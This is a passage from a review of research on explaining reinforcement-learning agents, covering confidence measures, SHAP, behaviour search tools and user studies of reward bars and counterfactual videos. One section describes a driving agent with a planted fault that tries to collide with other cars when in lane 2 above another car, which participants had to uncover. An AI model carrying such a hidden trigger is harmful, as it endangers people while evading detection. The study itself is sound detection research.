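Each measure is meant to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the lander's policy gives its four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The evenness is 0.68, so confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.68 = −0.36. Riskiness is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2.

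The factor of 100 makes goal conduciveness very sensitive to small changes in V̂. If V̂ rises by 0.001 per step, the measure is 0.10. It is 0.71 for a rise of 0.01 and 0.98 for a rise of 0.05, so it hardly distinguishes a good step from a much better one. Incongruity is the kind of error that training is meant to remove. If the last state had a value of 60, the reward is −0.3, the new state has a value of 64 and γ is 0.99, the outcome is 3.06 better than predicted. Rewards between −100 and 100 span 200, so incongruity is 3.06/200, or about 0.015.

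None of these measures compares the agent's choice with the right one. A lander that coasts with a probability of 0.97 while falling towards the ground has high confidence, and it will also have high value if it hasn't learned that this is dangerous. Incongruity would show this mistake only at the crash. An agent that correctly expects to lose can have an incongruity near zero until it loses.

Riskiness also doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. For agents with Q-values, the researchers recommend using the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, as in HIGHLIGHTS, which at least estimates how much reward a mistake would lose. Their own agent had no Q-values, so they used action probabilities instead. An agent could have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 whether the three unlikely actions would destroy the lander or only waste a little fuel. The researchers suggest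 that the measure might help to identify situations where one action is particularly undesirable, but the formula uses only the two most probable actions. With probabilities of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01, the agent clearly avoids the fourth action, yet riskiness is −1, the lowest possible score.

### A thousand battles

Sequeira and colleagues applied the measures to an agent in a StarCraft II battle. The agent starts at the bottom of the map with one of two kinds of infantry, Marines or Marauders, and has to destroy a command centre at the top. Enemy forces guard buildings at the sides. Capturing a factory usually gives the agent siege tanks, and capturing a starport gives it attack aircraft called Banshees. They are especially useful because they can fly over obstacles and the command centre has no defence against them.

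The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes with random starting conditions. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of them, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. To find out what distinguished these episodes, they grouped them using the measures alone:

1. They calculated 13 numbers at every step: the five measures, plus separate confidence and riskiness scores for each of the four types of unit.
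2. They compared every pair of episodes by *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses two sequences to find their best match. Two similar battles can therefore count as close even if one unfolds more slowly.
3. They merged the closest episodes into clusters, then merged those clusters into larger ones.
4. They chose the number of clusters with a score that rewards compact, well-separated groups. The best division had eight clusters, but one contained a single episode, so they used the second-best, which had seven.

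| Starting units | What happened | Value | Confidence | Goal conduciveness | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders | Attacked the command centre or a side building and failed | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Marauders | Won siege tanks, then wandered around | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Marines | Attacked an undefended command centre, or died attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
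| Marines | Won siege tanks, which wandered around while the Marines died in another attack | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Marines | Won aircraft and destroyed the command centre with them | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Marines | The same, but all the Marines died (three episodes) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Marines | Destroyed both side objectives, won siege tanks, then wandered around | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −0.17 |

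The clusters were bound to differ in these measures, since the measures produced them, but they also matched events in the game, which is more informative. The starting infantry separated the two largest groups, and the type of reinforcements separated many of the rest. In all three clusters with siege tanks, confidence was low and the tanks wandered, which suggests that the agent had not learned to use them. An engineer could respond by training the agent on more battles with tanks, a remedy they would not have inferred from the overall success rate of 36%.

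The table also shows that confidence is a limited sign of competence. The third cluster has a confidence of 0.31, nearly as high as the successful aircraft cluster, but it includes battles in which the Marines died. Riskiness follows confidence so closely that it adds very little information. Average incongruity, which the table omits, ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01. The researchers conclude that the agent clearly overestimated or underestimated some situations, but such small differences are weak evidence for that.

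### What SHAP attributes to the task

Sequeira and colleagues then used *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to examine which parts of the battle affected each measure. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its input features. It starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time, and averages the change each one makes to the prediction over the possible orders.

Suppose a model predicts the agent's value from two features, its distance from the command centre and the health of its units. The average prediction is −0.5, and the prediction for one particular state is 0.1. Knowing only the distance raises the prediction from the average to −0.2, and knowing only the health raises it to −0.4. Distance contributes 0.3 when added first and 0.5 when added second, for an average of 0.4. Health contributes 0.1 when added first and 0.3 when added second, for an average of 0.2.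 The two averages add up to 0.6, the difference between the prediction for this state and the average prediction.

The researchers described each state by 529 features, such as the size of each force and the orders given to each type of unit. They trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each of the 13 measures. The models for goal conduciveness and incongruity predicted poorly, so the researchers left them out. The others did well on held-out steps, but this test was fairly easy because the steps were split at random, so a model could be trained on one moment of a battle and tested on the next.

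Value depended most on the distance to the command centre and the enemy, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. The researchers also examined an episode in which the agent's confidence in using its aircraft suddenly dropped. The aircraft had turned away from the command centre, and the ground units had begun to attack enemy Marauders. The SHAP values pointed to these changes, and the researchers concluded that the aircraft had been "forced" to help the ground units. They suggest telling ground units not to fight when aircraft are available, or retraining the agent to avoid such fights.

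That advice may be right, but SHAP values can't confirm it. They explain the predictions of the tree model, which learned from recorded battles and could rely on features that correlate with low confidence without causing it. Some features also describe what the agent was doing. Aircraft turning away, for example, may result from the agent's uncertainty rather than cause it. An experimenter could test whether the enemy Marauders lower the agent's confidence by restarting the battle from that moment without them and measuring confidence again.

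### IxDRL, and an agent that was unsure but good

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) turned the measures into a software toolkit that works with several families of learning algorithms, and added two measures. *Familiarity* is high when several models, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience, agree about what will happen next. *Stochasticity* is meant to be high when the same action can lead to very different amounts of reward.

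The published formula for stochasticity can rate a very uncertain situation as completely predictable. It averages 1 − 4|D − 0.5| over the actions, where D measures how widely an action's possible rewards are spread. D is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if it is equally likely to be the best or the worst possible, and both cases give the minimum stochasticity of −1. A lander with an even chance of a perfect landing or a crash would therefore get the same score as one certain to land perfectly.

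The toolkit's results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show that an agent can perform well with low confidence. The robot scored very well and consistently, averaging 3,415 with a standard deviation of only 105, but its average confidence was −0.8. It was more confident about its foot than about its other joints, though its confidence about the foot varied, rising to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and reaching its lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence was low would constantly interrupt a robot that was already doing well.

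In the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Sequeira and Gervasio sorted 1,000 recordings, each covering one life, into five clusters. Two of the clusters contained recordings from early in the game. One had 451 short, low-scoring recordings, and the other had 226 with an average score of 318. They did not use scores to form the clusters, so the clustering found a real difference in performance. In each of two other clusters, with 70 and 63 recordings, all the recordings had the same score and length. The agent had apparently repeated the same play, so the analysis covered fewer distinct situations than the total suggests.

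Neither the 2022 work nor IxDRL included a user study, and no later study appears to have tested whether these measures help people decide when to rely on an agent. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers in this field. Engineers can still use the measures to find episodes to watch, but they need to check separately whether the agent fails in them.

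### Behaviour as a tendency

Rachum and colleagues use a *behaviour measure* m(π), which gives a number to a whole policy π, to describe habits that a measure taken at one step can't. One such habit is the music service's tendency to answer one request in ten with *The Final Countdown*. The measure could be the average probability of playing the song over a fixed set of requests. It would be 0.1 for the faulty policy, and an engineer could recalculate it after retraining to see whether the habit had weakened.

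The researchers base the definition on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of behaviour as a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations. They list four properties:

1. Behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose.
2. It recurs in multiple episodes.
3. It comes in degrees.
4. It is limited to certain states or certain aspects of the agent's actions.

The definition is broader than the list. Average reward also counts as a behaviour measure because it assigns a number to every policy, even though it isn't limited to particular states or actions. One of the paper's examples is the difference between the probabilities of two actions in a single state, which need not recur.

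Choosing a good measure is also difficult. For tailgating, Rachum and colleagues suggest taking states in which the car ahead is close and averaging 1 − π(slow down). But a car that always changed lane in those states would get the highest possible tailgating score, because it would never slow down. They discuss a similar difficulty with overtaking, where a measure based on moving left when the other car is 20 metres ahead would miss a policy that moves left at 10 metres.

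The researchers show why it can help to track a behaviour separately from the total reward. They trained a simulated car that earned reward for speed and for keeping right, and lost it for collisions. At first it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward it gained from speed exceeded the reward it lost from the additional crashes. To track this risky behaviour, the researchers picked six states in which turning or accelerating had led to a crash, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. The measure requires no new driving, but a policy could score zero on these six states and still crash in others.

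Rachum and colleagues propose three ways of explaining why a behaviour measure is high, but do not implement any of them. The first would identify the training experiences that raised the measure. The second would use Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to divide the measure among the features the agent observes. The third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure to a chosen level.

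Recent work suggests that the search for training experiences would need careful controls. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a language model to answer one nonsense word with another, then tested whether existing methods could find the training examples responsible. Ranking training steps by the size of their updates, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. In two of three training runs, this matched or beat the best method that used information about the behaviour. The methods mostly found steps at which the model learned something, rather than the examples that taught it the nonsense word.

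The search is easier for a small agent that stores its Q-values in a table, because a program can replay the whole training log without a suspect experience. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for 47 decisions by a simulated car. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, typically one, or cancelling their penalties made the car switch to the alternative action. This is strong evidence about single decisions, but retraining a large neural network for every suspect experience would take far more computation.

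### Searching for a behaviour

An engineer who suspects a weakness may simply want to see the agent in the relevant situation. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a search tool for this. The user describes the start and end of a clip with drop-down menus and can add a condition on what happens in between. For a car on a motorway, a query might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car, include a moment when the agent is no longer behind a car, and end in lane 4. The tool translates this into a logical formula:

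(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4.

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The program reads recorded episodes forwards until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then reads backwards to find the start. The menus for the motorway allow 30,000 different queries.

In a usability study, 40 people matched queries to videos or descriptions. They did significantly better than chance on all six questions and were right about 90% of the time on four of them. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

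Amitai and colleagues then gave 13 graduate students a driving agent with a planted fault. The agent drove normally until its car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to collide with other vehicles. Participants first guessed the trigger from two videos, then investigated with either ASQ-IT or a set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. An exact final answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1.

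| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after investigating | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact final answers | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched | 30 | 47 |

The scores are weak evidence for the clear advantage the researchers see in ASQ-IT. The groups were tiny, and the HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses. That group's decline is also partly due to the scoring. Before investigating, participants could earn 2 points for listing the right trigger among several guesses. The final answer had to be a single guess, so the three HIGHLIGHTS users who started with 2 points could not keep that score.

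The way participants worked is more convincing. One ASQ-IT user suspected the correct trigger and searched for clips that showed it, then for clips in which the car was above another vehicle but not in lane 2. HIGHLIGHTS users could not search for such counterexamples, and three of the five rejected the correct answer for a vaguer one. ASQ-IT users still need some idea of what to search for, and they can find only what was recorded. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression and then using ASQ-IT to investigate.

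### Where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, needs no query from the user but does need a second agent. In one study, 74 people compared three Frogger agents: the two with similar scores and an expert that averaged 110,000 points. DISAGREEMENTS helped participants pick the better agent more often than HIGHLIGHTS did, and the advantage was significant in all three comparisons, including the one between the two similar agents (p = 0.018).

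The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble even with the expert, which scored about twice as high as the others. Some participants called it indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. Participants were asked only which agent was better, but for the two agents with similar scores, it would have been more useful to ask where each was likely to fail.

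Another study, with 45 people, came closer to that question. Participants compared cars trained for different goals, such as driving fast in the right-hand lane or keeping away from other vehicles, and said which car showed a trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of two comparisons (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. In the other, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Its clips happened to show a car with an empty lane ahead, so the car could drive fast and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same kind of disagreement to compare two agents' preferences, based on the states they reach a fixed number of steps later.

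Each summary had only five clips, so a coincidence in a few of them could change people's impression of the whole policy. Counting how often each car used the right-hand lane over many episodes would have corrected the first of these errors.

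## Understanding as prediction and description

People can pick the better of two agents with little understanding of either, because a single clip of one performing badly can be enough to decide. Someone who understands an agent should also be able to predict what it will do next and describe how it makes decisions.

A person may have one of these abilities without the other. Someone who has watched a hundred landings may predict most burns correctly, because the lander usually fires just above the pad, without knowing whether it reacts to its speed, its height or a warning lamp. The engineer who trained the lander can accurately describe how it decides: it calculates four Q-values and takes the action with the highest. But the engineer can't use that description to predict the next action without knowing the four values.

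Researchers often test prediction, which is easy to score. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran experiments with 1,150 people on methods that highlight which parts of an input influenced an AI system's output. How much each method helped varied widely across three realistic scenarios. In a Pac-Man experiment, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps highlighting the important objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting the agent's behaviour.

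### A tank and four targets

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment that tested the same people on both prediction and description. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) analyse it in more detail in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers built their own strategy game because a game like StarCraft offers so many options that different observers notice different decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, surrounded by friendly and enemy objects such as forts and cities, and must attack one of them. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

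The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken a course in AI. They all saw the same 14 decisions, in one of four conditions:

- no explanation
- saliency maps, which the researchers made by altering an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's Q-values changed
- reward bars, with six components for each possible attack
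- both saliency maps and reward bars

At each decision, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what the agent did, together with any explanation their condition provided. After the last decision, they described the agent's method in their own words.

The researchers gave a description 25% for each of four points it made: that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximise its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Finer observations added a little, and most misconceptions took a little off.

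### Better descriptions

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the conditions were pooled, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012), but the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

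The marking scheme may have favoured the reward bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Participants could earn those marks by repeating what they had heard. The finer observations are therefore more informative:

| What participants noticed | How many noticed | How many of them had seen the explanation |
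|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It takes future score into account | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It is "paranoid" about harming its friends | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

About half of all participants saw reward bars, and about half saw saliency maps. Splits of 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 could easily arise by chance, so they are weak evidence that saliency maps helped people notice the agent's behaviour near death. All eight people who noticed the "paranoia" had seen reward bars, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

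### The agent that expected to hurt its friends

The researchers called one fault in the agent's values "paranoia". The trained agent apparently never attacked a friend if it had another option. Yet its reward bars often showed a large expected loss from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies.

The cause was the training method, drSARSA, whose component values include the effects of random exploration. By the end of training, the agent still picked a random target one time in ten. If half the objects on a typical map were friends and hitting one lost the agent 100 points (both numbers are invented), random attacks would lose it an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points per decision. The discount factor was 0.9, so a long series of future decisions counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 decisions, and the expected loss would be 45 points. If the agent were going to die after one more decision,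 the expected loss would be only 4.5 points.

The agent therefore treated a long life as a disadvantage, although the danger disappeared when the researchers switched exploration off. The participant with the best description worked out the consequence, saying that the agent attacked the largest and healthiest enemy base to take the most damage itself and so spare its friends later.

The distortion is much clearer here than in Cliffworld, where drSARSA's errors were close to zero. As with the HRA agent's imaginary gold, the bars were a bad forecast but accurately explained the agent's choices. Such an explanation is useful for finding a fault, though only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars found this one.

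### No clear gain in prediction

The explanations did not clearly help people predict the agent. Accuracy varied by decision, and no group improved over the session. Nearly everyone predicted decision 5 correctly, when there was only one enemy to attack. At decision 10, when the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong.

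Reward bars did seem to help participants predict one of the agent's habits. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, while many participants expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank. Enemy tanks appeared at decisions 3, 4 and 7, and both groups with reward bars predicted all three better than both groups without them. None of the six reward components was for damaging a tank, which may explain why the agent ignored tanks and why the bars helped people notice this. Even so, 77% of participants were wrong at decision 4.

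At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best, which the researchers attribute to overload. At decision 6, one participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemies' health, while a participant with no explanation picked the weakest enemy and was right. But four equally good groups would each come last at three or four of 14 decisions by chance, so these results on their own are weak evidence of overload.

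The timing evidence is better. At every decision, people with both explanations took longer than the basic task time plus the extra time that each explanation took on its own. They also accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time. The comparison of times isn't entirely fair, because they had up to four rows of saliency maps to study and the saliency group had one. Anderson and colleagues therefore calculated expected times for reading one to four rows, but they did not track how many rows people read. The comparison above uses the expected time for one row, which is the lowest.

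Reward bars also changed how people made predictions. Some participants imagined what the next set of bars would look like, instead of looking at the map, and chose the attack with the tallest ones. People with only reward bars did this 3.5 times on average over the 14 decisions, compared with once for people with only saliency maps. Those with only reward bars also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Imagining the bars didn't reliably lead to the right answer, though it is a sensible strategy for someone who can estimate them. Like the engineer with the lander, these participants knew how the agent decided but not the values it would use.

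### Contrast with a policy people already know

Contrastive explanations might reduce the load by leaving out what people already know. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, using a 20 × 20 grid maze. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze, moves down in the other, and stays put when blocked. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree gave a move at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the player differed from Alice and marked the other branches "same as Alice".

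The researchers used small versions of both trees, with four or five end points, and large versions, with nine or ten. They kept the results of 51 people after excluding 36 who failed the practice questions twice.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
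| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Participants also found small complete trees significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size. Contrastive trees did not do significantly better than complete trees on any measure, even when they were about half as large. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort, and that contrastive trees might help if the complete tree were too large to follow.

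The task put contrastive trees at a disadvantage because the player did the same as Alice in half the questions. In those questions, a participant with a contrastive tree had to follow the branches, read "same as Alice" and then work out Alice's move. The policies were also random rules with no goal, so neither kind of tree could explain why the player moved as it did. The experiment provides good evidence about how to write down a policy compactly, but little about whether someone who asks "why fire rather than coast?" should get a contrastive answer.

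### Showing the road not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested contrast of a different kind. Their method, COViz, shows what would have happened if the agent had taken another action:

1. Run the agent in a simulator and stop at a state.
2. Make it take its second-best action, then let it follow its usual policy for seven steps.
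3. Return to the original state and let the agent take its preferred action.
4. Show both futures in one video, with a red outline for the car that took the other action.

The program chooses which states to show by comparing the agent's estimates of the two states it ends up in, much as Amitai and Amir did for disagreements between two agents. The researchers first tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values, but in those states the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two futures looked almost identical.

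The researchers trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations for each car and judged which of two rewards influenced its driving more. In one study, each of 115 people saw the same kind of explanation for all three cars. In another, each of 49 people saw a different kind for each car.

| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
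|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants in the 49-person study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the 115-person study did not have this problem. The gain makes sense because the bars show which rewards favour an action and the video shows what the car does to earn them. It is less clear how far each explanation beat guessing. The paper describes COViz and reward bars as better than random, but someone guessing between two rewards would be right half the time.

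People's opinions were a poor guide to these results. In the 49-person study, 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked COViz first, although COViz had the lowest score. In the larger study, people who saw only clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7) and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Asking only for preferences, as van der Waa and colleagues did in their pilot, would have led a researcher to recommend a less effective explanation.

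COViz has the same limitation as a Q-value, because the agent departs from its policy for only one action. Amitai and colleagues suggest making the agent take a sequence of alternative actions, which would show a larger contrast but would no longer explain a single decision.

### Objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they feel satisfied or think they understand. An explanation should change what people can do, so researchers should measure that. For people who are debugging an agent, they propose five measures, which could apply to the lander as follows:

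| Measure | Question about the lander | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which engine will it fire next? | People may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Goal | Is it trying to land, hover or save fuel? | Researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Is it slowing down or straightening up? | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
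| Counterfactual | What change would make it coast? | The smallest change takes a lot of computation to verify |
| Time taken | How long does the person need to answer? | Times vary for many unrelated reasons |

For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring how well the team does its task, how long it takes, and how often the partners get in each other's way.

Each measure also restricts what an explanation may contain. If users have to predict the next action, the explanation can't mention that action, even if they would want it to. A counterfactual state likewise gives away the answer to a counterfactual question. Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge this restriction, which makes different kinds of explanation hard to compare, because a test that is fair for one may be trivial with another.

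Counterfactual questions are probably the best of the five for testing whether someone can both predict an agent and describe how it decides. For example, asking what the lander would do in a fast fall with the lamp off would separate people who think it reacts to its speed from people who think it reacts to the lamp.

The list does not include free description, which is how the eight participants revealed that they had noticed the tank's "paranoia". A multiple-choice test can detect only the kinds of understanding its designers thought of, and the researchers had to investigate the agent themselves to find out why its values were so negative. But free description takes much longer to mark, and the result depends on the marking scheme.

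### Easy decisions, experienced players and time limits

An objective measure can still be misleading if people would have done well without the explanation. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13 of the tank game, at least 75% of people with no explanation were right, which left little room for improvement. Averaging over all the decisions can also hide real effects. If an explanation raises accuracy by 20 percentage points at half the decisions and lowers it by 20 at the rest, the average effect is zero. Anderson and colleagues therefore analysed each decision separately, but with only about 30 people per group, the result for any one decision is weak evidence. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation, which would at least show which questions were too easy.

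Prior knowledge of games affected the descriptions more than the predictions. Of the 124 participants, 78% had played strategy games for ten hours or more. Among participants given no explanation, this experience correlated at 0.44 with the description score but only 0.09 with the prediction score. Among those given both explanations, its correlation with the description score was slightly negative (−0.19), perhaps because the explanations gave beginners knowledge that experienced players already had. The decisions about enemy tanks suggest that experience can also mislead people when an agent plays differently from a person.

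*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for easy decisions and prior knowledge by asking each person to predict the same action before and after reading an explanation. Accuracy was significantly higher after the explanation, but people may do better the second time just because they have had longer to think. A control group that answers twice without an explanation would show how much of the gain comes from the extra time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead tests whether people can identify what caused an agent's failure, which is closer to what an engineer needs to know.

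Time limits are harder to deal with. The tank experiment allowed eight minutes for each decision after the first, and people with both explanations ran out of time most often, so their results may understate what they could have learned with more time. Removing the limit would help show whether people can understand an explanation at all, but an operator who has to decide quickly whether to stop a robot needs one they can understand under pressure.

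Differences between the tests also make results hard to compare. In the 120-person StarCraft study, causal explanations improved prediction, but participants chose from three descriptions and had studied the explanations beforehand. Tank-game participants could choose any object on the map and learned as they went. Gyevnar and Towers call for standard tasks that research groups can share, and for tests in settings more complex than small grids.

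## Recognising an agent's goals, and overestimating how well one has

A lander trained to land and a lander trained to save fuel will probably both coast when they are high above the pad, so someone can predict this without knowing either lander's goal. Knowing the goal doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, because an agent can usually reach a goal in several ways. Gyevnar and Towers therefore treat naming an agent's goal and predicting its next action as separate tests.

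Researchers can objectively score how well people recognise an agent's goals. They train several agents in the same game with different reward functions, then ask people to work out each agent's goals without telling them which reward function that agent was trained with.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues ran two such studies for *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One used four cars on a motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. The other used three Pac-Man agents that put different weights on dots, power pills and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it treated them equally. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

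Each participant saw eight moments per car or five per Pac-Man agent. Some participants saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected because the choice of action mattered a lot, and others saw moments picked at random. Within each group, some people saw short clips and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers used stills because the bars change from one state to the next, so people who saw bars never saw the agent move.

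Even so, the bars helped more than the clips. People who saw bars for random moments did significantly better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, both in the motorway study of 127 people (p = 0.017) and in the Pac-Man study of 159 (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better than random clips only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). For people who saw bars, the way the program had chosen the moments made no significant difference overall.

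The choice of moments may have mattered when an agent's two priorities were close in value. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent valued ghosts only slightly more than dots. The table shows how often people judged these cases correctly.

| What people saw | Car | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
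| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |

In both cases, HIGHLIGHTS moments did better than random ones, with or without bars, and the researchers conclude that HIGHLIGHTS helps when priorities are close. This is plausible, since a moment when the agent's options differ a lot may also show a small difference in priorities more clearly. But the researchers report no significance test for these comparisons, and the margins of error for the car overlap (41% to 69% with HIGHLIGHTS moments and bars, 34% to 54% with random ones). HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars were no better than guessing for the car, and no condition was better than guessing for the Pac-Man agent.

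The studies also gave the bars an advantage. A person who sees a tall bar for speed and a short one for lane changes can almost read off the ranking, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition particularly well. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers by watching the agents play and looking at their Q-values, which are the numbers the bars display. They did this because the reward settings alone did not reveal the agents' priorities. An agent that earned 1 point per dot and at least 20 per ghost still concentrated on dots, because the maze is full of them. The motorway result is better evidence because the correct rankings there matched the reward settings.

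The agents in both studies learned by HRA's rule, which makes the bars poor forecasts. The bars can still be a fair guide to an agent's priorities, because the agent chooses actions by adding up the values they show.

Satisfaction ratings barely reflected the benefit of the bars. In the motorway study, they did not differ between conditions. In Pac-Man, bars worked much better than HIGHLIGHTS clips, but satisfaction averaged between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for people who saw bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips or both, and 4.93 for people who saw random clips. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) likewise found that combining reward bars with COViz-style videos of the action not taken improved accuracy without a significant change in satisfaction.

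### Four goals for Ms. Pac-Man

Towers, Du and colleagues set a harder test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Instead of comparing two rewards at a time, 100 people had to pick an agent's goal from a list of four. The researchers trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent for each goal:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
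| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

They included the last goal because someone debugging an agent has to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and about 5 in 100 people who guessed would get at least three of four questions right.

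| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent playing from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 44 |
| The rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 9 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 5 |

The two forward-looking explanations did better than the two about the next action, as one would expect if understanding an agent's goals is different from understanding its actions. But the most successful explanation was also the only video, so the study can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of seeing the agent move.

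It is also debatable whether a clip of the agent playing is an explanation. In the StarCraft study of causal explanations, the group given no explanation watched video of the agent. If a clip is not an explanation, then the other three methods in the goal-recognition study did worse than letting people watch the agent. That study had no group without explanations, but the sentence about the next action is a reasonable substitute. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using this kind of description as a baseline, to see how well people do without any information about how the agent decides.

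Clips worked better for some goals than for others. People recognised the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. For the dot-eating agent, more people chose the pills-and-ghosts goal (46) than the right answer (41). The two goals look alike in a short clip because Ms. Pac-Man eats dots on the way to an energy pill whether or not it is rewarded for them. Similarly, 28 people thought the agent trained to lose a life was after pills and ghosts, perhaps because running into a ghost to die looks much like hunting it.

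### What gave one goal away

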